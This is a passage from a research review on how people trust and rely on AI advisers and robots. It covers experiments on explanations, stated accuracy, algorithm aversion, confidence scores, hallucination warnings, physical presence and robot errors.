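If people rarely open sources, designers can put the evidence next to the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight factual claims to assess, with an AI's verdict on each and its certainty as a percentage. Two documents the AI had used were one click away on the same screen. One group also read an explanation of the verdict, another read why the AI was certain or uncertain, and a third got no explanation. For each claim, people could use the AI's verdict or do more research.

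People without an explanation relied on 72.8 per cent of the AI's correct verdicts and 35.5 per cent of its wrong ones. With an explanation of the verdict, these figures were 76.1 and 39.5 per cent, and with an explanation of the AI's certainty they were 71.4 and 32.1 per cent. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. Explanations did reduce how much people read. Of those without one, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 to 57 per cent of those with one.

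Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people have access to evidence. This is plausible, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment cannot show that it prevented overreliance. The option to do more research may also have made people more cautious, because they could reject a doubtful verdict without giving one of their own.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports a moderate correlation between trust and reliance, which comes from this experiment. But Warren and colleagues also report a negative correlation within each of the three groups. The groups hardly differed in trust or reliance, so the two results can't both be right, and the overall correlation is weak evidence about how closely trust and reliance are related.

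Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested explanations that directly described an answer's quality. Crowd workers compared a good answer with a poorer one and chose the one they trusted more, first without explanations and then with them. The explanations listed supporting passages, linked statements to sources, or identified aspects of the topic that an answer had missed. Workers chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and 165 with them.

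This large improvement shows that people can use accurate information about an answer's weaknesses. But all the explanations were truthful, and some included an explicit statement that the answer had no traceable source. Much of the problem would already be solved if chatbots could reliably identify their own unsupported answers. The sample was also small, with only 21 participants, six of whom supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

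Even people who know where an AI's answer is weak may not act on that knowledge. For *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a system that divides an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and marks those the papers don't support. They asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text using this system and an ordinary one with citations. The participants trusted the AI less after using the new system, but they changed no more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute this to time pressure and the mental effort of using the extra information, which fits the idea that people weigh the effort of checking.

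### Does the ability to check explain the differences?

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations from language models helped on one task but not on another. In the first task, eighty students each answered ten logic questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT), with an AI that was right on six of them.

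| What students saw | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the language model's explanations did better than the AI alone, which was 60 per cent accurate. They were also better at accepting its right answers and correcting its wrong ones, although they still left more than half of its mistakes uncorrected. With only 20 students in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

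The other task used visual puzzles in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern of shapes. Seeing an AI's answer raised accuracy from 24.6 per cent to between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, but adding an explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no significant difference. In a smaller study with the same kind of puzzle, 27 students saw the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Their accuracy was 49.8 per cent before the explanation and 48.8 per cent after it, while their average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

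Cohen and colleagues suggest that the explanations suited the logic questions because both were in words, whereas students had to translate a written explanation of a puzzle back into shapes. Similarly, in maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a drawn route helped people but written directions did not. However, the logic and puzzle tasks used different AI models, so the explanations may also have differed in quality.

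If people's ability to check answers generally explains the results, they should tell right answers from wrong ones better when they have something to check against, and explanations should help most in those cases. The table shows the share of right answers people accepted minus the share of wrong answers they accepted, in percentage points, for three experiments that allow the comparison.

| Experiment | What people could check against | Without explanation | With explanation of the answer |
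|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Their own knowledge | −11 | −5 |
| Kim and colleagues | Linked sources | 5 | 3 |
| Palod and colleagues | School science and maths | 8 | 17 |
| Warren and colleagues | Documents on the same screen | 37 | 37 |

The results fit the first prediction fairly well. Scores were highest when the evidence was on the same screen, and in Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources raised scores on the same set of questions. Comparisons between experiments are less reliable because the questions and the ways of rejecting an answer differed.

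The results contradict the second prediction. Explanations made almost no difference when people had documents or sources, perhaps because people could already find what they needed in the evidence. Explanations helped more with the exam problems, which Palod and colleagues had chosen because people would be unable to check the answers.

The content of the explanation may account for this better. An explanation of a physics problem or a logic question is an argument, and a reader can test some of its steps without knowing the answer, for example by spotting a dropped minus sign. An explanation of a factual question, such as how many people live in Brazil, mostly adds more facts, which the reader has to look up or take on trust.

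Bansal and colleagues' earlier experiment is a problem for this account. It also used law school logic questions, and it found no significant benefit from explanations, even when experts had written them. Cohen and colleagues reused those expert explanations, and their students did much better with the language model's explanations than with the experts'. Being able to follow an argument may therefore not be enough if the way it is written makes its flaws hard to see.

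## Experiments on accuracy, errors and stated confidence

A designer can tell people how often a system is right, or let them find out by using it, instead of explaining its answers. Studies use the word "reliability" for both stated and observed accuracy, and also for consistency over time. A translation app might have a stated accuracy of 95 per cent but get only seven of a traveller's first ten menus right. Consistency means doing equally well next month, which few experiments last long enough to test.

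### Stated and observed accuracy

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, compared the effects of stated and observed accuracy. In their first experiment, 1,994 people read about 40 real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. After each guess they saw a model's prediction and could change their answer. Some people knew nothing about the model's accuracy, while others had read that it was right 60, 70, 90 or 95 per cent of the time on earlier data. These claims were all true because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on the earlier data but made the same predictions about the 40 dates. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and that the model had been right on 80 per cent of the first 20 dates.

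Before this feedback, people followed the model more often if they had read a higher accuracy figure. Stated accuracy accounted for about 6.1 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, but only 1.4 per cent after the feedback. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

In a second experiment, with 757 people, the stated accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent and the observed accuracy was 55 or 100 per cent. The stated accuracy still affected people who had seen the model get a perfect score, but had no detectable effect on those who had seen it get 11 out of 20. They had good reason to ignore a claim of 90 per cent, since a model that accurate would get 11 or fewer right out of 20 less than once in 10,000 tries. But a third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared stated accuracies of 50 and 90 per cent, and this larger gap did affect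 people who had seen the model score 55 per cent. This suggests that a claim can still have some influence on people after they have seen evidence that refutes it.

In the first experiment, all ten groups followed the model more often after the feedback, even people who had expected 95 per cent accuracy and had just seen 80. Only 68 of the 1,994 people had scored at least as well as the model. Yin and colleagues suggest that people compared the model's score with their own, a sensible way to decide whether to use it. But when a model that was supposed to be 90 per cent accurate scored 55, even people who had scored lower did not clearly follow it more often.

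Twenty predictions are also weak evidence of how accurate a model is. A model with 90 per cent long-run accuracy has a 13 per cent chance of getting 16 or fewer right out of 20, and one with 70 per cent accuracy has a 24 per cent chance of getting 16 or more. Yin and colleagues warn that people may wrongly distrust an accurate model that starts badly.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

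Seeing how a model performs can also make people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to act as business school admissions officers and predict real students' percentile rank in their class. Before the main task, some people saw a statistical model's results for 15 students, some made 15 predictions themselves, some did both and some did neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

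The model's predictions were off by an average of 22 percentile points and the participants' by 27, so the model was the better choice. People who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had seen only the model's results rated it at 2.49. People's confidence in themselves did not fall significantly after they saw their own, larger errors. Across the paper's five studies, 83 per cent of those who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, yet they were among the people least likely to choose it.

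This loss of confidence may have been reasonable, because an average error of 22 points is large and people may have expected better, but they were wrong to choose an even less accurate alternative. A person's opinion of a system can therefore become more realistic while their decisions get worse.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite, that people relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm. In one of their experiments, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. The average weight on advice, meaning how far people moved from their first guess toward the estimate as a share of the distance between them, was 0.45 when they thought the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they thought it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because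 the algorithm had averaged 415 people's guesses.

People also gave more weight to algorithms when predicting the popularity of songs and how attractive one person would find another. People who made forecasts for a living relied on the algorithm less than the public did, and were less accurate as a result.

Logg and colleagues point out that their participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. In the 2015 experiments, people who had seen no predictions also chose the model more often than the human. But errors do not always reverse this preference. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

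Logg and colleagues also used a different comparison, testing an algorithm's advice against the same advice from other people, whereas most of Dietvorst and colleagues' participants chose between a model and themselves. People tend to undervalue any advice that competes with their own opinion, and the preference for algorithms weakened when Logg and colleagues let participants choose between an algorithm and themselves. This cannot fully explain the two teams' different results, because seeing the model's errors also made people less willing to choose it over a stranger's predictions.

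*Algorithm Appreciation*, Boston University's summary of the research, describes another suggestion, that people prefer algorithms when deciding for others but not for themselves. This fits the experiments poorly, because participants on both sides mostly made judgements about strangers and could earn money for themselves by being accurate.

A more convincing difference is how much control people had. Logg and colleagues' participants could move as far towards the advice as they liked, but Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had to accept all of the model's predictions or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) tested whether a little control would make people more willing to use a model. People predicted school pupils' percentiles on a maths test after reading that a model was off by 17.5 points on average. The table shows how many chose to use the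 model in two experiments, with 288 and 816 people.

| Changes people could make | 288 people | 816 people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 47% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 predictions | 73% | – |
| Up to 10 points on each prediction | 76% | 71% |
| Up to 5 points on each prediction | – | 71% |
| Up to 2 points on each prediction | – | 68% |

A change of two points makes little difference to a prediction that is off by 17.5 points on average, so people seem to care about having even a little say. Most changed the predictions by less than they were allowed. Those who could change each prediction by ten points changed it by about five. They predicted more accurately than people who could make no changes, because more of them used the model.

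These people had not seen the model make mistakes before they chose, but reading about its average error may have put many of them off. If so, disclosing a system's accuracy can cause the same reaction as showing its mistakes.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with 280 people who predicted demand for rental bikes. Some also saw charts of how the temperature, time of day and other factors affected the model's predictions. As before, people were more willing to use the model when they could change its predictions, but the charts had no significant effect. Of the 68 people who outperformed the model, 67 had access to its predictions.

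In both teams' experiments, as in many on explanations, the model performed better than most of its users, so getting people to use it was likely to help. Researchers would also need to test control with a model that performs worse than its users to find out whether control makes trust more accurate. If people adopted that model just as readily, giving them control would do harm.

### The timing of errors and the repair of trust

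Errors usually affect trust more than successes do. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports this from an experiment in which 75 people did 40 memory tests with an automated aid. Yin and colleagues describe a similar result from Kun Yu and colleagues (2017), whose participants looked for faulty items on an imaginary production line. In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) cite evidence that a system cannot fully regain the trust it loses through errors by making an equal number of correct decisions. Still, errors do not always destroy trust, since some people keep obeying robots that have plainly malfunctioned.

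Someone who simply tracked a system's success rate would also show these patterns, so they may not reflect unfairness to machines. If a system has been right 9 times out of 10, another success raises its rate from 90 to 90.9 per cent, while a failure lowers it to 81.8 per cent. A success straight after that failure raises it only to 83.3 per cent.

If people judge a system by its success rate so far, early errors also damage trust more than late ones. A failure after four successes lowers the rate from 100 to 80 per cent, but a failure after 99 successes lowers it only to 99. Studies of automation describe a first-failure effect, in which trust drops after a system's first failure and recovers slowly. If the drop is large even after a long run of successes, people are judging the system by something other than its success rate. Researchers could test this by showing two groups the same errors,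 at the start of the session for one group and at the end for the other.

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, people judged a model's mistakes more harshly than their own larger ones, which is better evidence that people judge models unfairly.

One way to repair trust is to explain the errors. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had learned why the aid might err. Knowing why increased both trust and reliance, sometimes when the trust was unwarranted.

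Knowing where a system fails is more useful than knowing why it fails. Knowing why can make its mistakes seem excusable without helping people spot the next one. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of recent research, describes work by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) in which descriptions of the cases an AI tended to get wrong helped people detect its errors in three kinds of task. Similarly, *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues in which warnings and endorsements helped people adjust an AI's forecasts for unusual cases.

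Giving people some control over a model can also protect their trust in it. In the last of Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on modifying a model, people who had been able to adjust its predictions were more tolerant of its errors and more willing to keep using it. As with explanations of errors, it is not clear that this effect would depend on whether the model was good enough to keep using.

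### Confidence scores and expressions of doubt

A model attaches a confidence score to a single prediction, so people can use the score to decide which answers to doubt. They cannot do this with stated accuracy, which is an average. Confidence scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80 per cent of the predictions with a score of 80 per cent are right. Many models' raw scores are not calibrated, so a designer who displays them may misinform people about reliability.

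Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that people trusted a model more when its confidence was higher, but this did not make their decisions more accurate.

Rechkemmer and Yin used the speed-dating task to study confidence scores and stated and observed accuracy. Higher confidence scores made people more likely to believe that the model's predictions were right, but did not reliably affect how much they said they trusted the model or how often they followed it. Stated and observed accuracy affected both reported trust and how often people followed the model. The two studies' results may differ because Rechkemmer and Yin compared models that were generally more or less confident, while the earlier study looked at differences in confidence between one model's predictions. People may find a score more useful for comparing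 answers than for judging a whole system. Rechkemmer and Yin also cite research by Suresh and colleagues suggesting that people's mathematical skill may matter.

Even perfectly calibrated trust may not improve decisions. Suppose an AI gives 80 answers with 90 per cent confidence and 20 with 60 per cent confidence, and both scores are accurate. A user who accepts everything gets 84 answers right, 72 from the first group and 12 from the second. Another user accepts the 80 confident answers and decides the other 20 cases herself. If she gets ten of those right, her total is 82, slightly worse than if she had accepted everything, but if she gets 15 right, it is 87.

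Confidence scores help only if the user does better than the AI on the cases where the AI is unsure. This is often difficult because the same cases can be hard for both, as when a doctor and a program read a blurred X-ray. Bansal and colleagues found that seeing an AI's answer and confidence helped people with a task involving beer reviews, but Cohen and colleagues found that adding probabilities did not help people with logic questions.

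In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked people to answer medical questions with help from a search engine that used a language model. When the system expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately. Impersonal wording, such as "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. These phrases help people choose which answers to reject only if a model uses them mainly when it is likely to be wrong. If it added them to every answer, they would only give people reason to trust it less overall.

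In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found a consistent gap between models' internal confidence, which researchers can calculate, and the confidence people inferred from the models' usual wording. According to Blanchard and colleagues, changing the wording to match the internal confidence narrowed the gap and helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. This improvement in people's judgment is a stronger result than a fall in trust would be.

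### Reactions to invented facts

Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. Blanchard and colleagues focus mainly on advisers that organisations offer to the public or their staff, such as an airline's chatbot or a hospital's medical assistant. People may assume the organisation has checked what the adviser says. In a 2024 case, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

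The review distinguishes scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance. All 18 studies in its summary examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. When someone accepts an invented fact, researchers therefore often don't know whether they suspected nothing, had doubts but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. A warning might help in the first case, but the second calls for easier checking and the third for better evidence. Few of the studies tested an organisation's own adviser, so their results may not apply directly to one.

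Recent experiments suggest that general warnings have little effect. Kıyak and colleagues (2026) found that medical students who saw the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes took its diagnostic advice about as often as those who did not. Spearing and colleagues (2025) reduced people's trust in AI as a source of information, but this did not reduce the influence of specific false claims that an AI had written.

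Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) tested three more intrusive methods with 400 people, who worked on logic questions and numerical estimates. The methods were a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of the words the model was least certain about, and advice that implied an answer without stating it. Each method reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. Some people became more confident after making a poor choice about whether to rely on the model.

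Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible false information in a language model's responses and watched 77 people use the model to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. Those who relied on it too much often pasted in whole paragraphs and did not first try to understand the task. They also hesitated over false information and then accepted it, which suggests they had doubts but did not act on them. A quick way to check the responses would probably help these people more than another reminder to be sceptical.

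People's satisfaction with a tool doesn't reliably show whether they have noticed its errors. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose a car using either a traditional search engine or one that used a language model. People preferred the one with the language model even when its mistakes made their decisions less accurate.

A model that does well on its own may still be of little help to its users. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios. The language models, all from 2024, identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases when tested alone, but people who used them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent. These people did no better than those who used their ordinary resources, such as a search engine. Advertising the 94.9 per cent figure to patients would therefore mislead them about how well they would do with the model,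 even though the figure is correct.

Trained professionals sometimes accept facts that AI has invented. By May 2026, a public database listed 1,434 legal cases worldwide involving material that AI had made up. We cannot calculate a failure rate from this number without knowing how many lawyers used AI and checked its work. But the cases show that the risk of professional penalties has not been enough to make every lawyer check.

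### When a system is nearly always right

Most experiments use systems that make frequent mistakes, because researchers need mistakes to study. If a system were right 99 per cent of the time, about two-thirds of people would see no mistakes in a session of 40 decisions like the one Yin and colleagues used. Researchers can therefore learn little from these short experiments about the most accurate systems, whose users have the least reason to stay alert.

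If checking an answer takes two minutes, someone who checks every answer from a system that is right 80 per cent of the time will find an error every ten minutes on average. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, they will find one every 3 hours and 20 minutes. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit. If so, many will stop checking when errors are this rare.

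This isn't necessarily a bad decision. If users catch half of the less accurate system's errors and none of the more accurate system's, they might miss ten wrong answers per 100 from the first and one from the second. But if that one answer gives a fatal dose for a drug, someone at the hospital still needs to notice it.

Automation researchers use the term "learned carelessness" for the loss of vigilance that follows a long period in which a system works well. In a 2005 experiment in a realistic simulator, experienced air-traffic controllers used a device that warned them several minutes ahead when aircraft might come too close. When the device failed near the end of the session, far fewer controllers noticed the danger than when they worked without the device. Experienced users have this problem too, and training does not easily overcome it.

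Consistency can make the loss of vigilance worse. People monitor a system much better when its reliability varies than when it stays constant. Consistent performance is a good reason to trust a system, but it also makes people less likely to notice when the system starts to fail. A sensible remedy is to direct users' attention to the few answers most likely to be wrong, if the system can identify them.

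## Experiments with robots and on-screen agents

A robot's body or an on-screen agent's smile can affect users' trust, even though it usually doesn't show how well the system works. The most influential explanation is the "computers are social actors" hypothesis, which Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed in 1994. Nass and Youngme Moon argued in 2000 that people treat computers socially out of habit. A computer's voice or reply triggers behaviour that people learned with other humans, even though they agree that a computer is not human and should not be treated as one.

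Several experiments support the theory. People rated a computer tutor with a female voice as more informative about love and relationships, and one with a male voice as better at technical subjects. They did more work for a computer that had helped them. They also rated identical news segments higher in quality when the segments played on a set labelled "News Television" rather than "News and Entertainment Television".

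Later researchers proposed that people react this way only when the machine offers enough social cues and they see it as the source of a message, not just a channel for someone else's. Nobody has established how many cues are enough. A talking robot meets both conditions more easily than a news feed does.

When researchers repeated early experiments on the theory 30 years later, they found that people no longer treated desktop computers socially. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) suggest that people have since developed habits specific to machines, while Kaptelinin and Dalli (2025) argue that the same device can be a social partner in one setting and a tool in another. If familiarity weakens social reactions, experiments in which people meet a robot for the first time may overstate its lasting effect on trust.

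### Physical presence

Most social robots do not lift or move anything, so a character on a screen could often do the same job more cheaply. Whether a physical body is worth the expense depends partly on how people respond to it.

In *The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents*, Bainbridge, Hart, Kim and colleagues (2011) asked people to move books with a humanoid robot that was either in the room or on live video. People readily greeted the robot and cooperated with it in both cases. But when it was in the room, they were more likely to carry out an unusual request, and they kept further away from it. Both differences remained when the researchers added three-dimensional information to the video to make the robot's gestures clearer.

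The researchers used the unusual request to test trust, but people may also obey because it is awkward to refuse someone standing in front of them. The robot was no more trustworthy in the room than on the screen, so even if its presence raised trust, people had no better reason to trust it.

An earlier study, *Effect of a Robot on User Perceptions* (Kidd and Breazeal, 2004), found that people responded better to a robot than to an animated character, but reacted similarly to the robot whether or not it was in the room. Different tasks may explain part of the conflict with Bainbridge and colleagues' results, since they also found no difference in ordinary cooperation. The tasks don't explain all of it, because Bainbridge and colleagues' participants also rated the experience more positively when the robot was present.

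The value of giving an adviser a physical body may depend on where the task takes place. In *Effect of Robot and Screen Agent Recommendations on Human Decision-Making*, Shinozawa and Yamato (2007) showed 178 people a series of colours and asked them to choose between two names for each, such as vermilion and carmine. Some had no adviser. Others heard a recommendation from a rabbit-like robot 30 centimetres tall, or from an on-screen agent that looked similar and had the same voice. The colours appeared either on a computer screen or on printed plates.

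| Comparison | Colours on a screen | Colours on printed plates |
|---|---|---|
| On-screen agent and no adviser | Agent swayed choices | No clear difference |
| Robot and no adviser | No clear difference | Robot swayed choices |
| Robot and on-screen agent | No clear difference | Robot swayed choices more |

Shinozawa and Yamato conclude that an adviser has more influence when it occupies the same kind of space as the task, physical or on-screen. This is plausible, since a robot can point at a printed plate more naturally than an on-screen agent can. But two of the three differences were only just statistically significant, and the robot and the on-screen agent did not clearly differ when the colours were on a screen. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that a body helps with physical tasks than that it is a disadvantage in on-screen ones.

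The participants also had nothing at stake, since the researchers told them that there were no correct answers. The adviser nodded when they agreed with it and shook its head when they did not, so some may have followed it to be agreeable. The result may apply better to advertising, which the researchers had in mind, than to medical advice.

Kiesler and colleagues (2008) found that people were more likely to choose a healthy snack after hearing health advice from a robot in the room than from a robot on video or an on-screen agent. *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* reports that people learned to solve puzzles better when a robot tutor was physically present. The 100 participants were divided into five groups, one of which received random advice from a robot. No group received random advice on video, so the experiment can't show whether physical presence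 also makes bad advice more persuasive.

Giving an agent a physical body does not improve every outcome. Powers and colleagues found that people remembered less of a conversation with a real robot than with a virtual one, and suggested that the real robot's novelty distracted them. A field study of product promotion found no significant difference in how much customers remembered after talking to a physical robot or a virtual agent, although the researchers had expected them to remember more with the robot.

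Li's *The benefit of being physically present* (2015) reviews 33 experiments. In general, robots in the room were more persuasive and made a better impression than robots or virtual characters on a screen. People responded similarly to robots and virtual characters when both were on screens, which suggests that sharing a room matters more than being a real machine. Li counted how many results went in each direction but did not average their sizes, so the survey cannot show how large the benefit is. It does show that more than one laboratory found robots in the room more persuasive, which is the early finding most relevant to reliance.

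### Explanations and appearance in the same experiment

Most studies of a robot's body or an agent's face do not show whether these features affect judgement, feeling or both. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2016) varied the explanations and visual presence of an online recommendation agent, then measured trust based on judgement (cognitive trust) and on feeling (emotional trust). Explanations mattered more for cognitive trust, and appearance for emotional trust.

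This supports Glikson and Woolley's framework more strongly than their own tables do, because the researchers did not have to infer which kind of trust they were measuring. The finding is about relative importance, so it does not rule out that an attractive agent also seems more competent. That would fit Shang and colleagues' experiment, in which a caring chatbot scored higher on both scales.

### Responsive and proactive behaviour

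Even small responses can increase a robot's influence. Shinozawa and Yamato's rabbit-like robot turned its head to follow people's movements. When the researchers switched this off for another 30 people, the robot's advice no longer had a clear effect compared with no advice. They found the same pattern with a different robot, which had only a head and neck, though each group had 14 people.

The evidence that head tracking caused the difference is weaker than it looks. The researchers compared each version of the robot with having no adviser, and did not report a significant difference between robots with and without tracking. Tracking increased eye contact, but more eye contact did not always go with more influence on people's choices.

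Friendly behaviour can also make people suspicious. In Lee (2010), participants preferred a computer that flattered them to one that made generic comments, but they doubted the flattering computer's claims more and were more likely to dismiss its answer. These doubts disappeared when participants had to do a second task at the same time. They could apparently separate liking from judgement only when they had attention to spare. Someone who consults a charming assistant while cooking may therefore be easier to mislead than someone who sits down to read its advice.

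Emotional displays may influence people partly by giving them information. Antos and colleagues (2011) found that people choosing whom to trust in a game preferred computer partners whose emotional expressions matched their actions. In a negotiation, expressions that carried no useful new information had little influence on people's decisions. Responding this way is more reasonable than trusting a system just because it smiles, but a designer can program expressions to match actions whatever the system's purpose.

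Other social behaviour builds closeness over time. Moon had a computer ask people increasingly intimate questions, worded as if the two were exchanging confidences. People then saw 20 products on either the same computer or a different one. Those who used the same computer said they were more likely to buy the products, even though the confidences had nothing to do with the products' quality.

Komiak and Benbasat found that perceived personalisation raised both cognitive and emotional trust. This increase is easier to justify, because a recommendation agent that understands a customer's needs may give better advice. Their experiment used two commercial agents, so it was more realistic than a test of an invented one. But real products differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell how much of the effect came from personalisation.

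Proactive robots, which act without waiting for a request, take a greater social risk, because a reminder that seems attentive at the right moment is an interruption in the middle of a conversation. *Human–Robot Interaction Strategy of Service Robot with Insufficient Capability in Self-Service Shop* (2026) gives the example of Churi, an assistant robot that a hotel withdrew after it interrupted guests' conversations and mixed up room-service orders. Because of the order mistakes, better social behavior alone would not have made it a good assistant.

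### Robots that people have seen fail

People's opinions of a robot can change without affecting what they do. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) introduced people to a home companion robot that behaved either correctly or faultily, then had it make several unusual requests. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy, but its faults did not seem to have much effect on whether they did what it asked.

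Compliance depended more on the nature of the request, such as whether its effects could be undone. Shredding a letter, for example, is harder to reverse than moving it to another room. Salem and colleagues' participants therefore seem to have considered the possible consequences of their actions rather than obeying blindly, while giving surprisingly little weight to the robot's record.

Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, tested what happens when the danger seems more serious. According to Georgia Tech's account of the experiment, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and drove round in circles. For several others, it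 stopped moving, and an experimenter told them it had broken down.

While the volunteers were in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building instead of the marked doorway the volunteers had used to enter. All of the volunteers followed its directions, even if it had performed badly earlier. They began to question it only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some followed its directions towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

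The experiment was unusually realistic because the volunteers, though never in danger, didn't know its purpose and had some reason to believe the fire was real. Using the back exit may have been reasonable, since there was smoke in the hallway they had come through. Following the robot towards a blocked room is clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Some volunteers may also have assumed that a university would not let a robot lead them into a fire.

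In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. Higher stakes can encourage people to check advice when they have time, as Vasconcelos and colleagues found with larger payments for solving mazes. People have little time to check in a fire, and the Georgia Tech researchers suggest that they saw the robot as an authority figure. An experiment with no urgency could therefore underestimate overreliance in an emergency.

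Errors can make a robot more appealing. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) compared people's reactions to a small humanoid robot programmed to make mistakes and to a version that worked properly. People liked the faulty robot significantly more, but did not rate it as significantly more or less intelligent. Social psychologists have observed a similar "pratfall effect", in which a competent person becomes more likeable after a blunder.

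People can like a robot more without trusting it more, and a clumsy robot in a laboratory does its users little harm. Someone who laughs when a robot misunderstands a question might react differently if it dropped her dinner or gave her the wrong pills. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* (2026), which studied robots that carried out the wrong action, reached the less forgiving conclusion in its title. It also reviews earlier work in which people lost trust in a robot's reliability after errors and became less willing to use it again.

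The kind of error probably matters too. People may find an awkward pause endearing but want to replace a robot that fails to make a delivery. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, found that nearly all the research they reviewed used technical failures, and only a few studies examined breaches of social norms.

People's visible reactions could help robots respond to such failures. *Working with roubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* describes work by Giuliani's team, who analysed videos of more than a thousand situations in which robots made errors. People moved their heads a lot, made few gestures and often smiled, so a smile would be a poor sign of satisfaction in these situations. The team trained a statistical model to detect errors automatically, which might allow a robot to warn its user when something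 has gone wrong.

### Why human likeness can repel people

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people feel more affinity for robots as they become more human-like, but only up to a point. A robot that is almost human, with small flaws in its skin or movements, seems eerie. Affinity rises again only when the likeness is nearly perfect. This dip in affinity is called the uncanny valley. Mori's graph of it illustrated a conjecture and was not based on measurements.

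A rival account blames a mismatch between looks and ability. A realistic face leads people to expect human conversation and good manners, and the robot disappoints them when it has neither. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Robot | Uncanny valley | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Almost human, before it does anything | Unease | No disappointment yet |
| Almost human, performs very well | Unease remains | Little or no disappointment |
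| Moderately human-like, performs badly | No special unease | Disappointment |

*Sharing spaces with robots in a home scenario* (Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2008) provides some evidence for the first step of the mismatch account. In a live trial, people who attributed more human qualities to a robot also had higher expectations that it would respect human norms of personal space. The result does not rule out the uncanny valley, because people could be both uneasy about a robot's face and disappointed by its behaviour. Gray and Wegner (2012) offer a third explanation, that human-like machines are unnerving when they seem able to feel.

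Unease about an imperfect face can make people avoid a competent robot, so reducing that unease may correct underreliance. Disappointment may instead lower expectations that were too high. A more realistic face would raise those expectations further, while a plainer one would give people a more accurate idea of the robot's abilities.

Human likeness often helps despite these risks. In an on-screen game, people treated very machine-like robots the same way as computer and human partners, but gave more praise and less punishment to robots that looked very human or animal-like. Hardly any participants believed they were really playing with a robot, so the result may reflect a reaction to the pictures more than trust in a partner.

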